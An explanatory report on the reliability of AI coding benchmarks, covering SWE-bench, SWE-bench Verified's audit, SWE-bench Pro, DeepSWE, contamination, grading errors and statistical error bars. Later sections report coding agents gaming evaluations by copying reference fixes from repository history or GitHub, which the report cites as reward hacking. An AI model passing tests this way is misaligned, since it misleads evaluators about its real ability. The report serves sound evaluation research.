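# The November 2026 test of AI coding tools and the reliability of coding benchmarks

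## What a coding benchmark measures and how a score is made

On 12 November 2026, local news sites in the United States carried Toptal's *How reliable are AI coding tools?* (2026), a report on a new test of each model's limits. Toptal, which supplies freelance engineers, reported gaps between the scores of models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Over the previous year, researchers and companies had found that older tests had leaked into training data, graded answers wrongly or become too easy.

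A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks and a procedure for grading the answers. Early benchmarks mostly used self-contained puzzles that a few lines of code could solve. Newer ones use tasks closer to a programmer's job, and they test coding agents, which are AI models that read files, run commands and edit code on their own until they judge the task done.

### One task from start to finish

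Suppose an open-source program helps small lending libraries keep track of their books. Its code is in a repository, which stores a software project's code and the history of changes to it. The program can export the list of borrowers as a spreadsheet file in which commas separate the columns. A user files a bug report because the name "Ortiz, Ana" is split across two columns, which shifts the rest of the row one column to the right. A volunteer later submits a pull request, a proposed change to the repository, that puts quotation marks around any name with a comma in it and adds an automatic check for this case. A maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes enter the project, accepts the pull request.

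A benchmark's makers can turn this history into a task. They give an agent the text of the bug report and a copy of the repository as it stood just before the fix. They hold back the volunteer's fix as the reference solution, which they accept as correct. They also hold back the volunteer's check, which becomes one of the hidden tests that grade the agent's work. The agent searches the code for the export function, reproduces the fault, edits a few lines, runs any tests it can see, and stops. A grading program then applies the agent's change to a clean copy of the repository, runs the hidden tests and records whether the change passed.

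Some of the hidden tests are fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and must pass after a correct change. In this example, one such test exports "Ortiz, Ana", reads the file back and checks that it contains a single name. The makers can confirm that it catches the fault by running it before and after the volunteer's fix. The rest are pass-to-pass tests, which pass on the old code and must still pass after the change. They cover plain names, accented letters, an empty list and the import of old files, so they catch an agent that fixes the export but breaks the import. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which established this format, required at least one fail-to-pass test per task and ran a median of 51 further tests to check that existing behaviour still worked. A task counted as solved only if every test passed.

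### The model and the harness

A model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software, such as Claude Code or Codex, that gives the model tools and runs it as an agent. When the model writes a request to open a file, the harness opens the file and returns the contents. In a long task, the harness also determines how much of the earlier work remains in the model's input. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

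The harness can greatly affect a score. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested one model on 169 tasks with two versions of a harness. The first kept the full record of the work. The second shortened older tool results as space ran out and intervened when the agent stalled or repeated itself. When the model had room for only about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, it completely solved 43 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. Lewis made that limit deliberately tight, and *Harness or Model?* (2026), a study of the same question, notes that the change made almost no difference when the model had plenty of room.

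The effect of a harness also varies by model, so it can't be subtracted from a score as a fixed bonus. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses under three models, and the harness nanobot trailed the best by 10.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash but by only 2.1 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A score may also partly reflect how well someone connected the harness to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

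Testers handle this in different ways. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran every model in one plain harness, which compares the models more fairly but is a weaker guide to the products people buy. Snorkel AI lists the model, the harness and the reasoning effort (a setting for how much a model thinks before and while it acts) in separate columns. *Position* (2026), a paper critical of current benchmarks, calls a leaderboard entry that gives only a model and a percentage uninformative.

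### From verdicts to a score

The simplest score is an all-or-nothing pass rate. Each task gets a 1 or a 0, so an agent that solves 45 out of 100 tasks scores 45%. The score doesn't reflect anything the tests don't check. An agent that fixed the export by pasting in 200 lines from elsewhere would get the same 1 as the volunteer with a tidy fix.

A rubric, a list of weighted criteria, can cover more. For the library program it might give 4 points for a correct borrower export, 3 for finding the same fault in the separate loans export, 2 for using the project's existing quoting function, and 1 for adding a useful test. An agent that does everything except fix the loans export gets 7 out of 10. The makers may also make the first item a blocking criterion, so that any solution that fails it scores zero overall. An agent that meets only the other three criteria then gets 0 instead of 6. Cognition's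 *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses this kind of scheme. Tests can check some rubric items, but matters of style usually need a person or a second model as grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that model graders vary from one run to the next and need calibration against human experts.

A rubric average of 45% does not show how many tasks a model solved. On 100 tasks, it could come from 45 perfect solutions and 55 zeros, or from 60 solutions worth 75% each and 40 zeros. The choice of pass rule can also change the ranking. Snorkel AI scores the same runs under three pass rules, and GPT-5.6 Sol gets 14% under the strict rule, 32% under iso and 71% under core. Among the four highest-ranked entries, GPT-6 Astra leads under strict, GPT-5.6 Sol under iso and Claude Opus 5.5 under core.

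Careful testers run each task several times because an agent seldom does the same thing twice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, harness and randomness setting ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The gap between a combination's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the model's deliberate randomness to zero did not remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the computing hardware remain. Two runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to different solutions. This variation also casts doubt on some harness comparisons. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites scores of 52.1% and 57.8% for one model under two harnesses, a gap of 5.7 points, which is within the range Bjarnason and colleagues found from repetition alone.

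The usual remedy is to average the results of several attempts. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), official entries to Terminal-Bench 2.0 must attempt each task five times. The average success rate of a single attempt is called pass@1. Two related measures describe consistency. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on a task has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. In one of the combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%.

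### Four ways in which a score can mislead

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a model's training data. If the volunteer's fix has been public since 2024, a model trained on public code in 2026 may reproduce it from memory, including a variable name that is not in the bug report. Its success would then be weak evidence of how it would handle a new bug. Private tasks are one defence against this. In October 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index of model ability so that 60% of it is based on private tests or held-back answers.

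A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. If five new models each solve the Ortiz task and 97 or 98 of the 99 others, their order means nothing. On the small coding test behind *SvelteBench Visualization* (2026), 39 models tie at 100%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 98.9%, below them and below several much cheaper models. In a podcast by Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds benchmarks, the host said that most benchmarks last months and very good ones last a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, replied that even a saturated benchmark is useful because it measures what models can now do.

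In a false acceptance, the grader passes a wrong solution. For example, an agent might delete the comma, so that the file reads "Ortiz Ana". If the hidden test only counts columns, this solution passes and leaves the library with a corrupted list of borrowers. An agent that fixes the borrower export but misses the same fault in the loans export would also pass, unless the makers had included a test for it.

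The opposite error is false rejection, in which the grader fails a correct solution. Another agent puts quotation marks around every name, whether or not it contains a comma. Spreadsheet programs read the file correctly, but a hidden test that compares it character by character with the reference solution's output will fail it. Anthropic describes a real case from an audit of Terminal-Bench, in which a task told the agent to write a script but not where to save it, and the tests looked in only one place. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task is most often broken if strong models fail it in every one of many attempts. Such tasks also hide saturation, because if 6 tasks in 100 reject all correct work, a perfect agent scores 94% and the benchmark still appears able to measure further improvement.

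### The arithmetic of chance

Even a benchmark with none of these faults would give a score that depends partly on luck, because its makers could have picked 100 other tasks of the same sort. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks as a random sample from a large imagined pool and estimates how far the score is likely to be from the average over the whole pool.

Take an agent that solves 45 tasks out of 100. Each solved task lies 0.55 above the average and each failed one 0.45 below it, so the average squared distance is 0.45 × 0.55² + 0.55 × 0.45² = 0.2475. For any average score p this works out to p(1 − p). Dividing by the number of tasks n and taking the square root gives the standard error:

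√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.2475/100) ≈ 0.05, or 5 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 35% to 55%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

The formula gives an upper limit for rubric scores, since partial marks lie closer to the average than ones and zeros do. The example of 60 solutions worth 75% and 40 zeros has a standard error of 3.7 points. These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. A tool may tend to pass or fail tasks from the same repository together, in which case the true error is larger. Miller found an error three times the simple estimate on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

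The 5 points cover both luck in which tasks the makers chose and luck in what the agent happened to do on each. Repeated runs reduce only the second. In an example from Miller, the agent's chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%. For 100 such tasks, the standard error is 5.0 points with one run per task and 3.4 with five, and more runs can't bring it below 2.9.

A second model might score 35%. If it faced a different set of 100 tasks, the errors of the two scores combine to √(5.0² + 4.8²) ≈ 6.9 points. Only a gap of more than 13.5 points would then be significant at the usual 95% level, so the 10-point lead could be luck. If both models faced the same tasks, comparing them task by task removes the effect of difficulty common to both. For example, both might solve 34 tasks and both fail 54, while the first model alone solves 11 and the second alone solves 1. Their results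 then differ on only 12 tasks, and the standard error of the gap is √((0.12 − 0.10²)/100) ≈ 3.3 points. The 10-point lead is now three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance.

The gain from pairing depends on how often the two models agree. If the first alone had solved 30 tasks and the second alone 20, the lead would still be 10 points, but its standard error would be 7, no better than with separate sets. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, with one run per task, the standard error of the gap is typically about equal to that of a single score. For 100 tasks and scores near 45%, that is about 5 points, so a lead must be about 10 points to be distinguishable from noise. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the error further. On a 164-task coding test, Wang puts the smallest detectable gap at 11 points for separate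 comparisons, 8 for paired ones, and 2 to 4 for paired comparisons with averaging.

A paired comparison needs each model's result on each task, but leaderboards often publish only averages. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports scores of 75.5% ± 4.7 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 73.5% ± 4.9 for Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of office work. These averages aren't enough to tell which model is better at the work, though the task-by-task results might be.

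## SWE-bench and why it lost trust, 2023 to early 2026

SWE-bench came out in October 2023 and became the standard test of AI coding. From August 2024, AI companies routinely reported scores on a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, when they released a model. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had led the clean-up, stopped reporting those scores. It had found that many of the remaining tests rejected correct work and that leading models had seen some of the answers in training.

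### How the tasks came from pull requests

Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting website GitHub. They selected pull requests that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), and that changed the project's test files. From these, they kept only the ones that installed and ran without errors and had at least one fail-to-pass test. This left 2,294 tasks, or about one pull request in 40. On average, the issue was 195 words long, the repository held 438,000 lines of code, and the reference solution changed 33 lines.

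The method needs little human labour, so it can produce thousands of realistic tasks. But a contributor wrote the hidden tests to check one particular fix, sometimes after a discussion with the maintainers, rather than to grade other people's solutions. The tests may therefore depend on a name or wording that doesn't appear in the issue.

The first models did very badly. The best of them, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked out files that seemed relevant, and the model wrote its whole change in one go rather than working as an agent. When the researchers gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the human fix had changed, it solved 4.8%.

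Because all this code was public, older tasks were more likely to be in the models' training data, so Jimenez and colleagues also checked whether models did better on them. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of the later ones, while GPT-3.5 did slightly better on the later ones. GPT-4 was the exception and did worse on the later tasks, though it was tested on only a quarter of the benchmark. The researchers found the results largely reassuring, but with so few tasks solved, the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

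### The checked subset of August 2024

By August 2024 the best agents solved 20% of SWE-bench. OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, where a test that understates ability is a hazard. Its staff noticed that some tasks were close to impossible. One asked for a fix to scikit-learn, a machine-learning library that ignored a setting called `copy`. The issue did not mention a warning, but the hidden test required the program to warn users that the setting was obsolete, in the exact words chosen after discussion in the original pull request.

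OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and SWE-bench's makers repaired the benchmark. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers judged each task separately, rating from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how far the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI took the harshest rating on each question and dropped any task that got a 2 or a 3 on either, or that had another serious flaw. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI dropped 68.3% in all.

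That left about 540 tasks. OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, then randomly chose others to bring the set to 500. Most were still small jobs. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take over an hour.

GPT-4o solved 33.2% of Verified with the best harness, against 16% of the original set. The model was the same, so the whole increase came from the choice of tasks. OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that it had mainly removed broken tasks rather than ones that were merely hard. Still, scores on Verified aren't directly comparable with Claude 2's 1.96% on the original set. OpenAI also warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

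### The rise to 80.9%

The startup Cosine soon reached 44% on Verified with its agent Genie, according to the podcast Latent Space. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team reported 65% with mini-SWE-agent, a harness with only 100 lines of Python. The best score was 74.9% about six months before OpenAI's withdrawal, and Claude Opus 4.5 raised it to 80.9% in late 2025.

Better harnesses account for part of the early progress. In 2024 OpenAI noted that on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early search-based harness and 28.3% with a better one. Harnesses are a poor explanation for the later progress, since one as simple as mini-SWE-agent leaves most of the work to the model.

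Scores then stopped rising. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in early 2026, which differed from its predecessor's score by 0.1 percentage points. The standard error at this level is about 1.8 points, so the two results are indistinguishable. OpenAI re-examined the tasks to find out whether the models had reached their limits or the remaining tasks were faulty.

### What OpenAI's audit found

OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* on 23 February 2026. The company had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

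In 49 of these tasks the tests were too narrow because they required a detail of the reference solution that the issue did not ask for. One issue asked for pylint, a program that checks Python code, to show type information in its diagrams. The hidden tests loaded a function named `get_annotation`, which the contributor had happened to create for the reference solution. A correct solution that used another name crashed before the tests could run.

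In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour the task didn't describe. For example, a pull request to the algebra library SymPy had fixed three separate bugs in one function, but the task described only the third. OpenAI's models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The last 7 tasks had various other faults.

The 59.4% figure is the share of faulty tasks among the 138 that OpenAI selected because o3 struggled with them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly gave it as the share for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500. Some of the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not select may be faulty too, but o3 solved those reliably, so few of them can have tests that reject all honest work.

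Even 16.4% is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI estimated in an earlier review. Its reasons were that maintainers had merged every original fix and three reviewers had checked every task. A merge shows that the contributor's own solution was good, but it is little evidence that the tests would accept a different one. The reviewers did consider that question, but they had to imagine the other solutions. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins said that faults are much easier to find when you can compare a strong agent's best attempt with the test. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

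The audit looked for false rejections. It was poorly suited to finding false acceptances because it left out the tasks that o3 regularly passed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) had already examined passing solutions from three agents on Verified and found that the benchmark's grading procedure weakened the projects' own tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises the result as 7.8% of passing solutions being wrong on average. At that rate, about 6 of Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9 points would come from wrong solutions, though the three agents were much weaker than Opus 4.5 and may have made different mistakes. The tests also can't show whether a maintainer would merge a passing solution, which the research organisation METR studied separately.

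### Signs that models had seen the answers

OpenAI became suspicious when its own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task came from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the correct detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, which the model could not have gotten from the task.

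To look for the same thing more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 could see the issue, the reference solution and the tests, and had up to 15 turns to draw out information from the other model. A judge model rated how much new and specific detail the other model gave. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and staff then read the examples that OpenAI published.

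All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and returned the substance of the issue and the changed lines of the solution. GPT-5.2 received the ID and part of a sentence from the issue, and produced the exact condition that the fix had added to Django's login code. The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker. The model quoted a comment and several lines from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word, but these were lines that the fix had deleted, so any agent attempting the task would see them in the existing code. The quotation shows that the model knew the file very well, but it is less clear that the model knew the solution.

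OpenAI published examples and reported evidence that exposure helped, but it did not say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, or how much more often a model solved the tasks it recalled. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later gave some figures for other models. The study's reviewers showed a model the issue one piece at a time, without the repository, and noted when it produced correct details it had not yet received. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows Django might work out from the description. Recall of the actual code change or the tests, which is much harder to explain by inference, occurred on more than 18% of the tasks.

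Researchers have also checked whether the tasks contain their own solutions. *What's in a Benchmark?* cites a study of 251 solutions by an early agent on SWE-bench. The study found that the issue already contained the complete solution in 32.67% of cases. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, objected that the study also counted solutions found in the comments under an issue, and SWE-bench's makers say they do not give those comments to the model. If the objection is correct, the true share is lower.

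### How much of the rise was exposure

A model that can recite a fix could have used its memory, but it might have found the fix anyway. Measuring how much memory affects scores requires changing whether the model can rely on it while keeping the difficulty the same. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) compared performance on the benchmark with performance on issues from outside it. According to *What's in a Benchmark?*, the study found that performance dropped on the outside issues, but those issues may simply be harder.

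Chen and colleagues got round this by disguising the benchmark's own repositories. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions throughout, shuffled the order of definitions within files and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behaviour. For example, `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The bug and the grading stayed the same, and each model worked in the same plain harness.

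| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, which partly explains its larger drop. Of the individual changes, renaming caused most of the decline in scores, and rewording the issue caused almost none. The agents also took more steps, and for the two models whose steps the researchers classified, over 80% of the additional steps were spent navigating the code. On one Django task, an agent needed 37 steps with the familiar names and 217 with the new ones to produce the same fix.

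The drop might only mean that disguised code is harder, since a skilled programmer would also slow down if someone renamed everything in Django. As a control, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their view that familiarity caused the drop on the older tasks, but the control is small. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on Verified, and the same proportional loss here would have been only four or five tasks, which is close to what chance alone could produce.

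The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of remembering the answers. Knowing Django's layout helps with real work on Django, and the disguise removes that advantage too. But a model that remembers the idea behind a fix may still recognise the bug under its new names. The effect of exposure could therefore be smaller or larger than the drops in the table.

Most of the rise since 2024 still looks like real progress. DeepSeek-v4-Flash solved 66.8% of the disguised tasks, twice GPT-4o's 2024 score on the undisguised set. The fixes were also already public when the first models scored 2%, so exposure alone was not enough to solve the tasks, although later models may have seen more copies of the fixes and remembered them better.

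Exposure could, however, account for the last few points. The step from 74.9% to 80.9% amounts to 30 tasks, and GPT-5.2 alone solved 31 that OpenAI thought nearly impossible without inside knowledge. OpenAI's evidence doesn't establish that exposure caused the gain, because the company did not report how many of those 31 tasks the earlier leader had solved. A model's success on one of these tasks may also mean that the task was possible without inside knowledge, rather than that the model was contaminated. OpenAI allowed that some models might guess the name `get_annotation`, and the pylint tests load it alongside a function called `get_visibility`, which follows the same pattern. The `edit_only` case is much stronger evidence of contamination because the model's reasoning shows where the name came from.

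The same doubt grew in April 2026, when Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. If none of the 82 faulty tasks could be solved honestly, a model with no prior exposure to them could score at most 83.6%. Mythos Preview must have passed at least 50 of them.

Anthropic checked whether memorisation explained the result. A Claude model compared each solution with the reference solution and estimated the probability that it was copied, looking for signs such as identical comments. Anthropic then removed the suspect tasks and rescored its models. Its main setting removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench tests, and this reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The lead on Verified had been 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, but acknowledged that Mythos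 Preview had probably memorised some of the harder tasks.

This is good evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence against the exposure OpenAI described, because a model that remembers only that the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` can write the rest of the code itself, and its solution need not resemble the reference. Newer tests provide better support. Mythos Preview also led Opus 4.6 by 77.8% to 53.4% on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI had found much less contamination, and Anthropic reported similar gains on internal tests that were not in any training data.

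### The makers' reply and the move to SWE-bench Pro

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, responded to OpenAI's article *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* in a Hacker News discussion in April 2026. Press agreed that Verified was saturated, but at 93.9%, and said that any developer below that score still had room to improve. Press added that all benchmarks eventually saturate and that the team had already built successors, but did not address the faulty tests or the contamination. Latent Space had earlier reported that the benchmark's original makers expected it to reach its ceiling between 87% and 95%, which implies fewer unusable tasks than OpenAI counted.

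The two sides disagree mainly about what a gain above 80% means. Press still sees it as progress. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president who worked on Verified, told Latent Space that the benchmark had been very valuable and that fixing a GitHub issue remains a useful skill to measure. But Glaese thought that at the highest scores it had begun to measure how well agents guess function names. The audit supports this for at least some tasks, though a score alone can't show which tasks a model has newly solved.

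OpenAI advised other developers to report results on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a test by the data company Scale AI with larger tasks and several programming languages. The same questioning by GPT-5 found fewer and milder signs of contamination on Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete solution from memory. Latent Space noted that OpenAI's models did not lead on Pro, so the advice did not obviously serve the company's own ranking. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

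## SWE-bench Pro and the audit of its grading, spring 2026

SWE-bench Pro was five months old when OpenAI recommended it in February 2026. Scale AI had designed it to have fairer tests than SWE-bench Verified and some protection against leaks. In May 2026 another data company, Datacurve, reported that Pro's graders had given the wrong verdict on about a third of the runs it reviewed.

### What Scale AI changed

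*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, divided into three sets. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. Scale AI keeps another 858 tasks, from 12 other open-source projects, private so that it can later check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The last 276 tasks come from code that Scale AI bought from startups, and it publishes scores on these but not the code. The audits described below all concern the public set.

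The open-source projects use copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software built from the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this legal risk to keep the code out of commercial training data. But the code is on the open web, and OpenAI had found that some of it had reached the models.

The tasks are larger and cover Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Reference solutions average 107 lines across four files, and none is shorter than 10 lines. On Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines.

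To prevent false rejections, Scale AI's staff rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements and the names of any new functions that the tests call. One task asks for Google Books as a new source of data for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The requirements include the name `stage_from_google_books`, which an agent could not be expected to guess. On a tight budget, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks with these additions and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives, but part of it may come from losing the help that the requirements give an agent in dividing up the work.

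The best model in September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 43.6% of the public tasks, while no model reached 20% on the startups' code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This exaggerates the progress somewhat, because 23.3% matches a GPT-5 result from runs limited to $2 per task.

### How Datacurve built DeepSWE

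Datacurve released its own benchmark, DeepSWE, on 26 May 2026. It has 113 tasks from 91 repositories, in TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Rust and Go. Programmers wrote every task specifically for the benchmark, so there was no earlier pull request for a model to have memorized or to look up. Many of these programmers maintain or contribute to the projects concerned, according to *DeepSWE*, a talk by one of Datacurve's engineers (Shi, 2026). One task is to extend etree, a Go library, with functions that compare and merge XML files.

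DeepSWE has shorter prompts than SWE-bench Pro and longer reference solutions. Its prompts average 2,158 characters, and its reference solutions add an average of 668 lines. By Datacurve's count, the averages for SWE-bench Pro are 4,614 characters and 120 lines.

The task authors also wrote the hidden tests by hand, and tried to check only behaviour that a user of the code could observe. Suppose a task asks for a function that runs code supplied by the user, whether that code finishes at once or after a delay. One test supplies code that finishes at once, another supplies code that takes 10 milliseconds, and both check that the supplied code ran to the end, so the agent can organise its own code however it likes. Tests taken from a pull request often call the contributor's internal functions instead, as the pylint tests on Verified did.

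### What the audit counted

For the audit, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. An AI judge then read the agents' changes and decided whether each one solved the task. SWE-bench Pro's graders had an 8.5% rate of passing work that the judge considered wrong and a 24% rate of failing work that it considered correct. The rates for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

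VentureBeat describes one of the false rejections. The original contributor had reorganised some code into an internal helper function. An agent solved the problem correctly by putting the same logic directly where the program used it. It failed because the hidden tests tried to import the helper, which existed only in the contributor's version.

The 24% false rejection rate and the 8.5% false acceptance rate must both be shares of all reviewed runs, because VentureBeat reports that about 32% of all verdicts were wrong, which is the sum of the two. If the 24% were a share of the correct solutions and the 8.5% a share of the wrong ones, the overall error rate would lie between them. Noqta's *AI Coding Benchmarks Are Broken. Here's What to Measure* (2026) does read the 24% as a share of correct solutions. It reports 789 runs for SWE-bench Pro, so the two rates, taken as shares of all runs,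 give about 189 false rejections and 67 false acceptances.

The 789 runs covered only 30 tasks, and errors cluster by task because a test that imports a missing helper will reject nearly every correct solution. The rates are therefore less certain than the number of runs suggests. In the worst case, where each task's grader either always rejects correct solutions or never does, the standard error of the 24% is about 8 points and the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 39%. The judge can also be wrong, so it is more accurate to describe the results as disagreement between grader and judge than as an error rate. Datacurve's later technical report does so, according to a summary of Shi's talk.

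### How grading errors shrink a gap

Let p be the true success rate, r the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects, and a the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The observed rate is then

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

The first term is the correct work that passes, and the second is the wrong work that passes. Noqta's reading of Datacurve's figures gives r = 0.24 and a = 0.085. With those values, a model with a true rate of 70% would score 0.70 × 0.76 + 0.30 × 0.085, or about 56%, and one with a true rate of 50% would score about 42%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 13.5 because the errors multiply every gap by 1 − r − a, here 0.675.

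The figures are shares of all runs, so the grading errors shrink the gap between the models even more. If 60% of the runs were truly correct, the graders rejected 24 out of every 60 correct solutions, so r is 0.40. They accepted 8.5 out of every 40 wrong ones, so a is about 0.21. The two models would then appear to score 48% and 41%, and the 20-point gap would shrink to about 8 points. The result hardly changes if the truly correct share was 50% or 70%. Detecting an 8-point gap takes more than six times as many tasks as detecting a 20-point gap.

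The formula assumes that r and a are the same for every model, which cannot be quite right. A perfect agent would score only 60% with r at 0.40 and 76% with r at 0.24, yet the best model had reached 80.3%. Datacurve's 30 tasks may have included an unusual number of bad ones. Or some models may pass unfair tests more often than others because they guess or remember the names that the tests expect. In that case, grading errors could change the order of models as well as narrow the gaps between them.

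### Answers in the repository history

An agent can also pass an unfair test by copying the reference solution. SWE-bench Pro gave agents each project's full history, including the later change that solved the task. In Datacurve's sample, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each took the answer from this history in over 12% of runs. VentureBeat reports that such runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Shi's talk gives these two figures as shares of all runs, which doesn't fit the original report. Gemini models copied the answer in about 1% of runs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. With about 90 runs reviewed per model, 12% is only about 11 runs, but the difference between Claude and GPT is too large to be chance.

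Programmers often read a project's history to understand its code, so it is not strange for an agent to do the same. But a pass that depends on a fix copied from that history gives little evidence of whether the agent could have written one.

Others found the same leak. CAIS had already hidden the history and blocked access to GitHub in its own version of the benchmark. Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% on that version, slightly more than the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. Copying therefore probably added little to Anthropic's figure, although the two tests used different harnesses. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and competing models, later found much more copying by a newer model. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest setting, retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro.

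Some of these passes remain when the answers are removed, because a model may be able to solve a task even if it chose to look up the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them. The 114 it failed may overstate its dependence on copying, since some of its own solutions may have been correct but failed a test written around the reference solution.

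### The ranking in May 2026

On DeepSWE's first leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 70%, GPT-5.4 56%, Claude Opus 4.7 54%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 32% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 28%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro, scored zero. DeepSWE scores spanned 70 points, compared with about 30 on SWE-bench Pro.

A copy of the launch page, *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents*, gives margins of error of 4 points for GPT-5.5 and 5 points for each of the next two models. These are about one standard error on 113 tasks, so 95% intervals would be roughly twice as wide. GPT-5.5's 14-point lead was probably real, but the 2-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 could easily have been chance.

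VentureBeat takes Haiku's sharp drop as a sign that easier and possibly contaminated tests had inflated some models' scores. The length of the tasks alone may explain the drop. As a crude comparison, if one DeepSWE task is like five SWE-bench Pro tasks in a row, a model with a 39% chance of completing each would complete all five less than 1% of the time.

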